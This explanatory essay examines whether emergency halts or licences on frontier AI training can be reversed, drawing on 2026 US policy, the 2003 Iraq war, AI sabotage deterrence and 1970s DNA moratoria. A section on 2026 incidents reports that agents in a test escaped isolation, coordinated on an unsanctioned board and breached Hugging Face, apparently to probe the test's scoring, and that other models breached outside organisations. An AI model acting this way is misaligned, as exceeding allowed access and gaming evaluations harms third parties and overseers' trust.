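# Halting or licensing frontier AI training before harm occurs: can emergency measures be reversed?

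## What is being halted, and what it would mean to reverse it

A frontier training run is the computation that produces one of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models of its time. A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, carry out these runs in large data centres over weeks or months. In 2026, members of the United States Congress proposed several laws that would let the federal government stop or block models it considers dangerous, and campaigners called for a halt to all frontier development. Most of these proposals would allow the government to act before a model had harmed anyone.

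Acting before harm occurs relies on a forecast, and forecasts are sometimes wrong. A government can halt training that would have done no harm (a false alarm) or allow training that then leads to harm (a missed threat). The damage from a false alarm depends largely on whether anyone can and will lift the measure once the evidence changes, and on how much the developer recovers at that point. That recovery depends partly on how companies build these models.

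### Training runs, checkpoints and weights

A large language model is a neural network, a long sequence of arithmetic operations whose result depends on billions or trillions of adjustable numbers that engineers call weights. Training begins with random weights. At each step the training software feeds the network a batch of text, measures how badly it predicts the next word or word fragment, and nudges every weight in the direction that reduces the error. In its simplest form the rule is

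w(t+1) = w(t) − η · g(t)

where w(t) stands for all the weights after step t, g(t) for the gradient (the rate at which the error grows as each weight grows), and η for the learning rate, a small number that sets the size of the step. A large run repeats this hundreds of thousands of times or more. Later stages follow, above all reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the software strengthens whatever behaviour earned a high score. Developers use "training run" for either stage, so an order to stop "training" has to specify which computation it covers.

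Lawmakers usually identify frontier runs by size. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (roughly, single additions or multiplications). The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill before the US House of Representatives, includes a cost test that requires training to have used over $100 million of computing at US cloud prices, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). These thresholds are only proxies for danger, so a regulator that relies on them will sometimes stop a large harmless run and miss a small dangerous one.

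A halted training run can be resumed from its last checkpoint. The training software regularly saves a checkpoint to disk, containing the current weights, the running averages for each weight that it uses to compute the next update, the position in the training data and the step count. Engineers save checkpoints because hardware fails often. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training on some 16,000 graphics processors. At 14 bytes per weight, a common figure, a checkpoint for a model with one trillion weights takes up about 14 terabytes, which fits on a single large hard disk. An engineer who loads it onto a comparable cluster six months later can continue from the saved step, losing only the work done since the last save.

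The finished weights are also a file, which makes them easy to copy and hard to control. A company that keeps the weights on its own servers and sells access over the internet can switch the model off for everyone and later switch it on again. An order to halt can prevent a release, but it cannot recall copies once the company has published the weights or someone has stolen them. Anyone with enough hardware can run a copy without the developer's knowledge and retrain it to remove its safeguards. In early 2023, someone posted the weights of Meta's LLaMA model on a public forum about a week after Meta began sharing them with approved researchers. Government review carries a little of the same risk. The Congressional Research Service, in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), warned that gathering sensitive model details in federal systems could make those systems a target.

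### Orders, licences, pauses and withdrawals

Public debate uses "pause" and "shutdown" loosely, for measures that differ in who decides and in what happens if nobody decides anything.

A halt order legally requires a developer to stop a training run, or switch off a model, that would otherwise be lawful. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from three members of the House, would let the Commerce Secretary issue emergency halt orders (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026). The developer may continue until it receives such an order, so it is up to the government to act.

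A licence moves that burden to the developer. The law forbids the activity until an authority approves it, so a slow, understaffed or unfunded agency has the same effect as one that refuses. Hashim and colleagues describe Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act as a full licensing regime that would require approval before advanced models are released. A developer could still train a model without approval but might then be unable to sell it.

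In a voluntary pause, the developer itself decides to stop. For example, OpenAI reports in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it suspended part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks in August 2026. A company can end such a pause whenever it chooses, and no outsider has a right to a review that could shorten or prolong it.

Withdrawing a deployed model takes a finished product out of use but does not affect training. Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all users on 12 June 2026, after the US government directed it to cut off foreign nationals, and that the government lifted most of its restrictions eighteen days later. This example suggests that the categories can overlap, since the company withdrew the models in response to a binding order.

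### Legal and practical reversibility

A measure is legally reversible if someone has the authority and the duty to lift it. It is reversible in practice if lifting it restores what was lost, including computing time, staff, customers and competitive position.

Legal authority to reverse a halt is common, but a duty to reconsider one is rare. An official who can issue an order can generally withdraw it, and Congress can repeal any statute it has passed. Senator Bernie Sanders, for example, has proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence (AI that exceeds human-level intelligence), as AP reported in *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). A later Congress could repeal such a ban at any time, but a permanent ban sets no date by which Congress must review it. Under a sunset clause, a power or order expires on a set date unless someone renews it, so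 continuing it requires a decision. Under a lifting condition, the halt ends when a finding specified in advance is made, so the decision depends on evidence rather than a date.

Suppose a developer plans a 100-day training run on 100,000 processors, and the government orders it to stop on day 60. Six months later an inquiry finds no danger and the order ends. If each processor costs $2 an hour, the cluster costs $4.8 million a day, so the developer had spent $288 million by the time of the order and needed another $192 million to finish.

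| What the order interrupted | What returns | What does not |
|---|---|---|
| Training progress | The checkpoint from day 60, intact | The work done since the last save |
| Computing time | Use of the cluster, if the developer kept it | Up to $883 million of idle time (184 days at $4.8 million) |
| Staff | The engineers who stayed | Those who left, with their unwritten knowledge of the run |
| Customers | Buyers whose contracts allowed for delay | Buyers who rebuilt their products around a rival's model |
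| Competitive position | Permission to compete | Six months, if rivals kept training |
| The model itself | The planned model | Its novelty: the design and data are now half a year older |

In this example the idle processors cost more than the entire run would have, but that figure depends heavily on how the order is drafted. If the order names only the one run, the developer can avoid much of the loss by using the processors to serve existing customers or do other research. If it closes the whole cluster, the developer bears the full loss. The effect on competition depends on which developers the order covers. An order against every domestic developer costs more in total but leaves their ranking roughly unchanged. An order against one company lets the others take its position, and neither kind of order stops developers abroad.

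The checkpoint is the only item in the table that does not deteriorate with time. The developer loses staff, customers and market position each week, and a start-up whose only product was the halted model may have closed before the inquiry ends. A review after two weeks therefore helps the developer much more than a generous appeal after six months, even if both would reach the same finding.

### What officials can learn during a halt

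The inquiry in this example found that the run was harmless, but in practice a halted run produces no evidence about whether it was dangerous.

If officials halt a training run, they cannot learn from a quiet year afterwards whether the model would have been dangerous. Let p be the probability they assign to the run producing a dangerous model, and let q be the probability that a dangerous model would cause visible harm within a year. If the run goes ahead and no harm is seen that year, the probability that the model is dangerous falls to p(1 − q)/(1 − pq). With p at 10 per cent and q at 50 per cent, it falls to about 5 per cent. If officials stop the run, the model cannot cause harm either way, so the probability stays at 10 per cent after a quiet year. That year is therefore not evidence that the halt worked, as its supporters may claim, or that it was unnecessary, as its opponents may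 claim.

Evidence for lifting the order has to come from other sources. Testers can examine the saved checkpoint, developers can study smaller models trained in the same way, and investigators can reconstruct any incident that prompted the order. None of these is a full substitute. The checkpoint from day 60 is not the finished model, and testing a capable model carries its own risks. Still, an order that forbade all use of the checkpoint would remove one of the few direct sources of evidence about whether to resume training.

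The other complication is that missing a threat may also be irreversible, because nobody can call back published weights or a pathogen designed with a model's help. If M is the loss from a missed threat, F the loss from a false alarm, and p the probability that the threat is real, halting gives the lower expected loss whenever p is greater than F/(F + M). If M is 99 times F, a probability above 1 per cent is enough. People close to the industry have put the risk much higher, but for AI as a whole, which doesn't give a value of p for a particular training run. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the chance that AI's future goes very badly at one in four, AP reports, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell compares the pursuit of superintelligence to Russian roulette.

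Economists make a more careful case for waiting. Arrow and Fisher, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), showed that when one option is irreversible and better information is coming, the reversible option deserves extra weight, even from a risk-neutral decision-maker. Applied to AI training, the argument favours a halt, but it depends on two conditions that a halt may not meet. Information has to arrive during the wait, and a halt alone produces little. The halt also has to be reversible in practice, and the table shows that this is only partly true. President Donald Trump regards the industry as critical for global competition, according to AP, and anyone who shares that view will also count a lost national lead as irreversible. Much of the disagreement over early action is about which of these losses is larger and how much anyone would learn by waiting.

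### Who can stop a training run today

Emergency powers reached the political agenda after a series of incidents in 2026. Between 11 and 13 July, agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision) built on OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during an internal OpenAI test of hacking ability. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned board. About 700 of them joined the attack, mainly, it seemed, to work out how the test's scoring program worked. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the breach, according to Broadband Breakfast. On 30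 July, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured tests, Anadolu Agency reported. All of these breaches began in testing, so an order that halted only training at that point would not have prevented them.

The main federal instrument, Executive Order 14409, predates the attack. Trump signed it on 2 June 2026 after backing away from an earlier draft inspired partly by the release of Anthropic's Mythos model, as Cameron reported in *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (2026). The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs agencies to build a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models count as "covered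 frontier models". Developers may request that determination, give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and help choose those partners. Slaughter and May report that an earlier version set the period at 90 days.

All of this is voluntary. Under section 3(c), the review provisions cannot be read as authority for a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit to develop or release a model. If the reviewers dislike what they find, nothing in the order lets them stop the model's release or training. The Congressional Research Service pointed to gaps that would open if major developers declined to take part, or if the criteria proved too narrow or the review too short. The order also creates no rights enforceable against the government, so a developer could not rely on it in court if a review ran past 30 days.

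The government may be going further in practice than the order's text provides. In June, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued that the order amounted to involuntary preapproval, citing the withdrawal of Fable and OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. In July, CNBC cited two unnamed people in reporting that officials were choosing which companies could use the newest models, in an article republished as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). A White House official denied that the administration approves releases. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) nonetheless called the framework voluntary in name only.

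Outsiders have had little way to settle the dispute. The administration finalised the framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), and it was still unpublished when Conner wrote *The Many Open Questions* (2026) in mid-October. The reported interventions all concern access and release, and none involved officials stopping a training run. They still raise a problem for legal reversibility, because a developer that complies with an informal request may have no written order to appeal and no expiry date to wait for.

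The legal journal Just Security argued that the administration could not lawfully have created a formal licensing scheme without an existing statute or a new law, and that courts would have blocked the attempt. If courts treated model software or outputs as protected speech, a licensing law would have to meet the standards that the Supreme Court set for film censors in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), which include prompt decisions, quick access to a judge and a burden of proof on the government.

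The Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute, gives the president broad authority to direct private industry for national defence. Lawfare observed that its powers of compulsion were written for steel mills and tank factories and fit disputes over AI safeguards awkwardly. When Lawfare wrote, the act had been extended through September 2026. The Biden administration had used it to make developers report on their training activities, a much smaller demand than making them stop.

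In the United States, only the developer's own management can certainly stop a training run. A cloud provider could cut off computing power if its contract allowed, and a judge could issue an injunction if someone brought a suitable case, but neither is a system of public control. The White House accord that six technology companies signed on 29 September did not change this, because it consists of voluntary internal controls, audits and board oversight (Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord*, 2026). On 3 December the companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, 2026).

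Congress had enacted no new federal power to stop or license training by 4 December 2026. The AI Kill Switch Act was in committee in late November. Its revenue test requires a system to have earned at least $500 million in the previous year, which appears to exclude a model still in its first training run. AP found no clear consensus on which ideas could reach final legislation. Lau, Frame and colleagues report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Democrats take control of both chambers in January after winning the midterm elections. The federal task force on AI is due to report around the start of February. If the SAFE AI Act passed, only its emergency orders would be available almost at once, and most of its other provisions would take effect 18 months later.

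## The Iraq war of 2003 and how doctrines of acting first treat error

If Congress creates a power to halt AI training, officials will have to decide how much evidence of danger justifies using it. Governments have argued since the nineteenth century about a similar question, when a state may use force against an enemy that has not yet attacked. The 2003 invasion of Iraq is probably the best-documented case of governments acting first against a threat that turned out not to exist.

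### How the demand for an imminent threat weakened

In December 1837, British forces crossed the Niagara River into the United States and burned the *Caroline*, a steamboat supplying rebels in Canada. Britain called the raid self-defence. Daniel Webster, the US Secretary of State, replied in 1841 that Britain would have to show a necessity that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation", and that the force used had stayed within the limits of that necessity. Lord Ashburton, the British envoy, accepted the principle the following year but insisted that the raid had met it. International lawyers still start from Webster's standard, known as the *Caroline* test, when they discuss anticipatory self-defence. Some of them hold that the UN Charter, which allows self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", does not permit a state to act before an attack.

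Webster's standard permits very few false alarms. By the time an attack is imminent, the evidence for it is usually visible (troops massing at a border, for example), and the defender would learn little by waiting longer. But a defender who follows the rule may miss a threat that gives no warning.

Action against an imminent attack is pre-emptive, while action against a danger that may arise later is preventive. DVIDS's *U.S. National Security Strategy Based on American Values*, a US military news article, gives the Arab-Israeli war of 1967 as the classic example of pre-emption, on the grounds that Israel struck an Egyptian military poised to attack. Historians still disagree about whether Egypt would have attacked. A preventive war involves much more doubt, since it relies on a forecast of what an enemy will acquire and how it will then behave.

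President George W. Bush's National Security Strategy of September 2002 blurred this distinction. Its chapter on weapons of mass destruction, *Prevent Our Enemies from Threatening Us, Our Allies, and Our Friends*, argued that deterrence had worked against a cautious Soviet Union but would work less well against "rogue states" and not at all against terrorists seeking martyrdom. Such enemies could hide their weapons and use them without warning, so a defender could not count on seeing an army mobilise. The White House therefore proposed to "adapt the concept of imminent threat" and to act "even if uncertainty remains as to the time and place of the enemy's attack". O'Hanlon and Rice (2002) observed in *The New National Security Strategy and Preemption* that this stretched the accepted idea of pre-emption to cover preventive war, in which a state may use force without evidence of an imminent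 attack.

In the strategy, the White House promised to weigh consequences, improve its intelligence, consult allies and use measured force. These safeguards all apply before the decision, however, and the chapter contains no procedure to follow if the intelligence proves wrong. In the chapter, the White House also admits uncertainty only about when and where an enemy will attack, and assumes that the threat exists.

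The "one percent doctrine" goes further, because it applies even when the existence of a threat is in doubt. The journalist Ron Suskind named it after a remark he attributes to Vice President Dick Cheney. In PBS NewsHour's *The One Percent Doctrine*, Suskind describes a briefing in November 2001 at which Cheney learned that Osama bin Laden had met Pakistani nuclear scientists shortly before the attacks of 11 September. Cheney reportedly said that if there was a 1 per cent chance that the scientists were helping al-Qaeda to build a nuclear weapon, "we have to treat it as a certainty ...", and added that this was not about analysis or a preponderance of evidence. The American Prospect's *Doctrinal Errors* describes the doctrine as separating analysis from action and making mere suspicion the standard.

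The quotation comes from one reporter's account of a closed meeting, and it concerned al-Qaeda and Pakistan rather than Iraq. Washington Monthly's *The One Percent Doctrine* (2006) also pointed out that the administration did not treat every 1 per cent threat as a certainty. No government could, because there are far too many such threats. Officials who hold such a doctrine still have to choose which threats to act on, and the doctrine does not help them choose.

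### What the inspectors found in Iraq

In October 2002, US intelligence agencies concluded in a joint assessment, the National Intelligence Estimate, that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The nuclear judgement relied heavily on Iraq's attempts to buy aluminium tubes, which most of the agencies thought were for centrifuges to enrich uranium. Britain and the United States also alleged that Iraq had sought uranium from Niger. The State Department's intelligence bureau did not accept the nuclear judgement, and specialists at the Energy Department doubted that the tubes were for centrifuges. Even the majority thought Iraq probably could not build a bomb before 2007 unless it obtained the nuclear material abroad.

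UN Security Council resolution 1441 gave Iraq a "final opportunity" to disarm, and inspections began on 27 November 2002, according to a UN summary. Hans Blix led the inspectors responsible for chemical and biological weapons and missiles, and Mohamed ElBaradei led the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which handled nuclear questions. In *Oral introduction of the 12th quarterly report of UNMOVIC*, Blix (2003) reminded the Council that Iraq had gone four years without inspections before that.

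ElBaradei reported in January 2003 that his inspectors had so far found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. According to UN News' *IAEA chief* (2003), he expected to give "credible assurance" within a few months that none existed, with sustained Iraqi cooperation. Britain's Chilcot Inquiry later quoted his plea for those months, which he called "a valuable investment in peace".

On 7 March ElBaradei said that the documents behind the Niger allegation were "not authentic", according to Dawn's *ElBaradei debunks proof against Iraq as fake*, and that 218 nuclear inspections had found no plausible sign of a revived programme. His inspectors had also found no indication that Iraq intended the tubes for anything except rockets, PBS (2003) reported. These findings removed two main supports of the nuclear case. The Iraq Inquiry quotes ElBaradei as expecting to complete a thorough assessment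 "in the very near future".

The evidence on chemical and biological weapons was less clear. Blix still had questions about stocks that Iraq claimed to have destroyed, and he told the Council that verification would take months rather than weeks or years. In March 2003, a fair-minded person could have believed that Iraq was hiding some chemical weapons. It was much harder to believe that Iraq was close to a nuclear bomb, the possibility that made the threat seem intolerable.

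Blix then prepared a programme of the key remaining disarmament tasks. If the Council had adopted it, Iraq and its opponents would have had something close to a lifting condition, because completing the tasks would have been a reason to call off the war. At the Council's request, Blix brought the document forward by ten days, from 27 March, according to UN News' *Outlining disarmament tasks for Iraq, Blix laments lack of time for inspections*. But the UN withdrew its inspectors on 18 March, and Blix introduced the programme on 19 March, the day the war began. A month later, Blix (2003) said in *Notes for briefing the Security Council on UNMOVIC's Readiness to Resume Operations* that the Council "naturally took no decision" on it.

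The Iraq Survey Group, which the US-led coalition set up to search for the weapons, reported in autumn 2004 that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme and destroyed its undeclared chemical stockpile in 1991. It found no stockpiles of the kind governments had described before the war, but concluded that Saddam Hussein had hoped to rebuild his capability once sanctions ended. Britain's Chilcot inquiry concluded in 2016 that the country had joined the invasion before exhausting the peaceful options, and that ministers had presented the threat with unjustified certainty. The inquiry reported that at least 150,000 Iraqis, and probably many more, had died by July 2009.

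### Why contrary evidence did not stop the war

The inspectors' findings did not change the decision for several reasons. Resolution 1441 required Iraq to prove that it had disarmed, and officials who were sure that the weapons existed could take an empty site as a sign that Iraq had hidden them. The US Senate's intelligence committee found in 2004 that analysts had collectively presumed that Iraq had active programmes and had played down evidence that it did not. Chilcot's panel found that neither Britain's intelligence assessors nor its policymakers had ever examined the possibility that Iraq had no such weapons.

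Supporters of the war also had a serious argument that the inspections depended on military pressure. According to the United Nations summary, some Council members said Iraq had made its recent disarmament moves only because of the imminent threat of force. ElBaradei thought international pressure might explain why Iraq had cooperated better in the previous three weeks. If so, the inspections relied on an army that could not wait in the Gulf indefinitely, and a long delay might have weakened the inspections. This was a reason to set the inspectors a deadline, but it does not explain why the deadline had to fall in mid-March, when they were asking for months more.

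The US government could have called off the invasion until the last day, but no law or resolution required it to reconsider if the inspectors found nothing. Congress had authorised force in October 2002, with no expiry date, and left the president to determine whether diplomacy had failed. Once the invasion had gone ahead, the mistake could not in practice be reversed, because the US could not restore the state it had overthrown or the army it had disbanded.

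### Osirak and the programme that went underground

Israel had taken preventive action against Iraq on 7 June 1981, when its aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-supplied research reactor near Baghdad that Iraq had not yet started up. Prime Minister Menachem Begin argued that Iraq would use it to produce plutonium for bombs, and that bombing a working reactor later would spread radioactive material. The reactor was under IAEA safeguards, and the UN Security Council unanimously condemned the strike.

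Defenders of the raid credit it with keeping nuclear weapons out of Saddam Hussein's hands before the Gulf War of 1991. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer disputes this in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), arguing that the reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium for weapons and that Iraq had no dedicated weapons programme until the attack prompted one. Iraq then put far more people and money into enriching uranium in secret. The IAEA reports that its inspectors discovered and dismantled that programme in the 1990s.

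Both accounts may be partly right, because Israel could have closed off the plutonium route and also strengthened Iraq's determination to build a bomb by other means. Nobody can observe what Iraq would have done with an intact reactor. It is better established that Iraq moved its programme into secrecy, and Western analysts then underestimated it before 1991. Their wariness of repeating that mistake probably made them slower to believe the inspectors in 2003.

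### What a 1 per cent threshold assumes

The doctrines differ mainly in how probable a threat must be before a government acts on it. The rule given earlier for halting a training run applies here too. With p for the probability that the threat is real, L for the loss from a missed threat and C for the cost of a false alarm, acting is better when

pL > (1 − p)C, or equivalently p > C/(C + L).

This assumes that acting always removes a real threat and does no harm unless the alarm is false. As before, a 1 per cent threshold requires L to be 99 times C. Whether that is plausible depends on the response. If a false alarm means wrongly detaining a few scientists, a nuclear explosion in a city would be far more than 99 times worse. If it means invading a country and 150,000 people die, the missed threat would have to kill nearly 15 million to be 99 times worse, counting deaths alone. A small probability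 can therefore justify a response that does little harm without justifying one that does much more. Treating the threat as a certainty hides this difference, because a government facing a certain nuclear attack would choose the strongest response it had.

The best defence of acting early is that waiting for proof may be fatal. Condoleezza Rice, then Bush's national security adviser, warned in September 2002 that the smoking gun might turn out to be a mushroom cloud. The formula partly supports her, because it does not require proof, and the probability needed for action falls as L grows relative to C. A government that insisted on near-certainty before acting against a nuclear threat would also be making a serious error. But L is usually a guess about an event that has never happened, and anyone who makes the guess large enough can justify almost any action.

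The simple formula also leaves out the ways in which action can go wrong. Suppose that acting provokes retaliation costing R, whether or not the threat was real, and that it removes a real threat only with probability s. The threshold becomes (C + R)/(C + sL). With C set at 1 and L at 99, modest changes in these assumptions raise it considerably:

| Assumption about acting first | Probability needed to justify it |
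|---|---|
| It always works and provokes no retaliation | 1% |
| It works half the time | 2% |
| It always works, but retaliation costs 9 | 10% |
| It works half the time, and retaliation costs 9 | 20% |

A government that acts on a hundred separate threats, each with a probability of 1 per cent, should expect 99 false alarms for every real threat it stops. If every false alarm has the same cost, C, the policy breaks even when the loss it prevents, L, is 99C. But the costs may rise as allies stop believing the warnings and the public stops supporting the response. If the first false alarm costs C and each later one costs 2 per cent more than the one before, the 99 together cost about 305C, roughly three times the loss prevented.

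The most important omission for Iraq is what a government can gain by waiting. Suppose officials think there is a 50 per cent chance that the threat is real, L is again 99 times C, and a few months of inspections would settle the question. Acting at once has an expected loss of 0.5C. Waiting has an expected loss of 49.5hC, where h is the chance that a real threat would strike during the delay, so waiting is better if h is below about 1 per cent. US agencies believed that an Iraqi bomb was probably years away, and inspectors were already in the country, so h was arguably very small, at least for the nuclear threat. It would be larger for a terrorist group that might already have a weapon, and the case for waiting would be weaker.

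A very low threshold for action also makes inspections less useful, because they rarely settle a question completely. Suppose inspectors have a 90 per cent chance of detecting a programme if one exists, and they find nothing. A prior probability of 50 per cent then falls to about 9 per cent. That is a large drop, but 9 per cent is still far above a 1 per cent threshold. To bring the probability below 1 per cent, the inspectors would need about a 99 per cent chance of detecting a real programme, which they could hardly promise in a country the size of Iraq. If senior officials did reason as Suskind reports, almost nothing that ElBaradei could realistically have found would have changed their minds.

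### Sabotage between states as AI policy

A similar logic entered AI policy with *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), which considers what states would do if a rival came close to building superintelligence. They expect any state's aggressive bid for dominance through AI to meet "preventive sabotage by rivals". They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which neither side could launch a nuclear attack without suffering one. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation, and Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google.

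*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) sets out the reasoning behind deterrence in reply to critics. A state with sole control of superintelligence might develop weapons that overpowered every rival, perhaps even undermining nuclear deterrence. Rivals could not rely on its promises of restraint, and they would also suffer if it lost control of the system. Rivals could interfere because frontier AI depends on large data centres that are hard to hide or protect. The activity most likely to provoke them is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research entirely on their own and design their successors.

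Hendrycks and Khoja describe this as pre-emption and compare it to US action against Iran's nuclear programme. By the usual distinction it is closer to prevention, the word the original paper uses. A recursion would take months to years to produce superintelligence on most projections they cite, and the state that obtained it would still have to decide to attack. They still expect powerful states to regard a rival's sole possession of superintelligence as an imminent threat, which stretches "imminent" to cover a danger that is some way off, as the 2002 strategy did.

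The main objection is that a state may act on a mistaken reading of its rival. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) gives the example of US officials who see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is about to pull ahead, when it is preparing a national cloud computing service. They order sabotage, and China retaliates. A state could also miss a real advance, since new algorithms matter as much as hardware and are harder to see from outside. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior US policymakers with a capable model that needed much less computing infrastructure than its American rivals. Each side may also strike early because it expects the other to do so, a pressure that the simple threshold formula does not include.

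Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, compare the proposal with nuclear deterrence and find that it lacks most of the features that make deterrence stable. The launch of a nuclear missile is unmistakable, but AI progresses in small steps, none of which clearly justifies an attack. They also doubt that the threats are credible. The US nuclear posture review of 2018 raised the possibility of a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, so China might rather risk American dominance than nuclear war. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), written for the research organisation RAND, makes a related case. It warns of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side watches the other with near-paranoia, and Mazarr repeats the warning in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*.

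Hendrycks and Khoja answer that these dangers come from the race to superintelligence itself. States with poor information and much to lose would be tempted to strike even if no one had proposed a theory of deterrence. To make such strikes less likely, they recommend agreed steps of escalation, talks about which activities are unacceptable, and verification that would let each side check the other's data centres. They also deny that deterrence needs precise lines. They note that the United States has never specified exactly which cyberattack on its power grid would bring a nuclear response, and that no rival has taken the grid down.

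This reply is persuasive about where the danger comes from, but less so about false alarms. Vague lines may discourage a rival from going too far, but they do not help an intelligence agency tell a recursion from an ordinary training run. Verification would help, and Hendrycks and Khoja acknowledge that the more stable forms of their proposal include it. But rivals would have to agree to it first, and much of the necessary technology is undeveloped, so for now the proposal depends on the kind of intelligence that was wrong about Iraq.

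It is also unclear how much sabotage would achieve. Rehman and colleagues, quoted by Hendrycks and Khoja, argued that a state loses about as much by giving up its programme as by having a rival destroy it, so it may as well risk continuing. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that the threat of sabotage could still push states towards safer methods and force them to spend resources on protection. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) finds it implausible that deterrence would permanently stop AI progress rather than slow it, but considers deterrence worth discussing if there were strong evidence that a catastrophe was imminent.

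No authority could revoke an act of sabotage if the suspicion behind it proved false. A developer whose training run had failed could return to a checkpoint, and a state could rebuild a data centre over months or years. The victim would probably also move its work to places harder to observe, as Iraq did after Osirak. Wildeford and Delaney mention hidden and underground facilities as a possibility. The next decision about whether to strike would then rest on even poorer information.

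Mazarr proposes instead that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, learn more about each other's progress and make their societies more resilient. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also favours resilience, to avoid disaster however AI develops. These approaches tolerate false alarms much better, because a hardened power grid is useful even if the feared system never appears. But they depend on superintelligence arriving gradually and unevenly, as Mazarr expects. If one state did make a sudden leap, resilience might not be enough for its rivals.

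### Where the comparison with a domestic halt order fails

A government that wrongly halts a training run within its own borders does much less harm than one that wrongly invades a country or sabotages a rival. The developer loses money, staff and market position, but nobody is killed and the checkpoint survives. The developer can sue or move abroad, but it cannot retaliate with force. With a lower C and almost no R, the formula justifies a halt at a lower probability than it would a war. Because a mistaken halt does less harm, officials may be tempted to order halts often, and the damage from repeated false alarms could add up as investors and engineers leave the industry.

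The available information also differs. Iraq was a hostile state with reasons to be ambiguous, and the Iraq Survey Group found that Saddam Hussein had wanted Iran to believe he might still have the weapons. A developer under a halt order usually wants the order lifted, which gives it a strong reason to open its records, but also a reason to present them favourably. With suitable legislation, a government could require documents, question employees and send in its own testers instead of guessing from satellite images of a data centre.

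Errors in a domestic halt are harder to discover, however. The coalition learned within about eighteen months that Iraq had no stockpiles, because it occupied the country and could search it. No search can show whether a halted training run would have caused harm, so a mistaken halt could last longer than the mistaken belief about Iraq's weapons did, even though it does far less damage.

A temporary halt is arguably more like the inspections than the invasion, since it can hold a situation steady while investigators work. This depends on someone being assigned to investigate, and on a date by which officials must act on the result. The comparison with war is closer if the feared model is in another country, because a domestic order cannot stop a foreign developer. A government that halted its own companies while a rival continued would face the same arguments about sabotage that Hendrycks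 and his critics are having now.

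## Two moratoria on biological research: recombinant DNA and gain-of-function

Two moratoria have paused some biological research while people investigated whether it was dangerous. In July 1974, a group of molecular biologists asked colleagues around the world to postpone certain genetic engineering experiments, and most of that work could resume about seven months later. In October 2014, the US government stopped funding experiments that might make influenza and two other viruses more dangerous, and the pause lasted more than three years. Neither halt followed a known injury from the research. Only the first led to an investigation that largely settled the dispute about risk.

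### The experiments that stopped in 1974

Recombinant DNA is genetic material from different organisms that has been joined together. Talbot's *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* describes the basic method. Many bacteria contain small loops of DNA called plasmids. A researcher cuts a plasmid open with an enzyme, mixes it with DNA cut the same way from another species, and puts the combined loop into a bacterium. Whenever the bacterium divides, it copies the foreign DNA along with its own.

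The first objection came in June 1971, when Robert Pollack, an instructor at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, learned that Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford planned to put DNA from a monkey virus, SV40, into the bacterium *E. coli*. Pollack and Cobb recall in *Are there any good experiments that should not be done?* (2022) that Pollack worried the experiment might cause cancer in people, because the virus caused cancer in hamster cells and *E. coli* grows in the human gut. Berg held off because he could not be certain that he and his staff were safe, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

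Some scientists thought caution had drawbacks too. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* recounts that at a meeting in January 1973, Francis Black of Yale warned that safety precautions would reduce the number of grants and delay progress against cancer. He said that researchers who believed in that goal should accept some risk.

By that summer other researchers had put a working gene for antibiotic resistance into *E. coli*, and the National Academy of Sciences turned to Berg for advice. His committee replied in an open letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974). It asked scientists to defer experiments that gave bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and experiments that linked DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself, such as a plasmid. The members admitted they were acting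 on "potential rather than demonstrated risk". Several of them, including Berg, were postponing experiments of their own.

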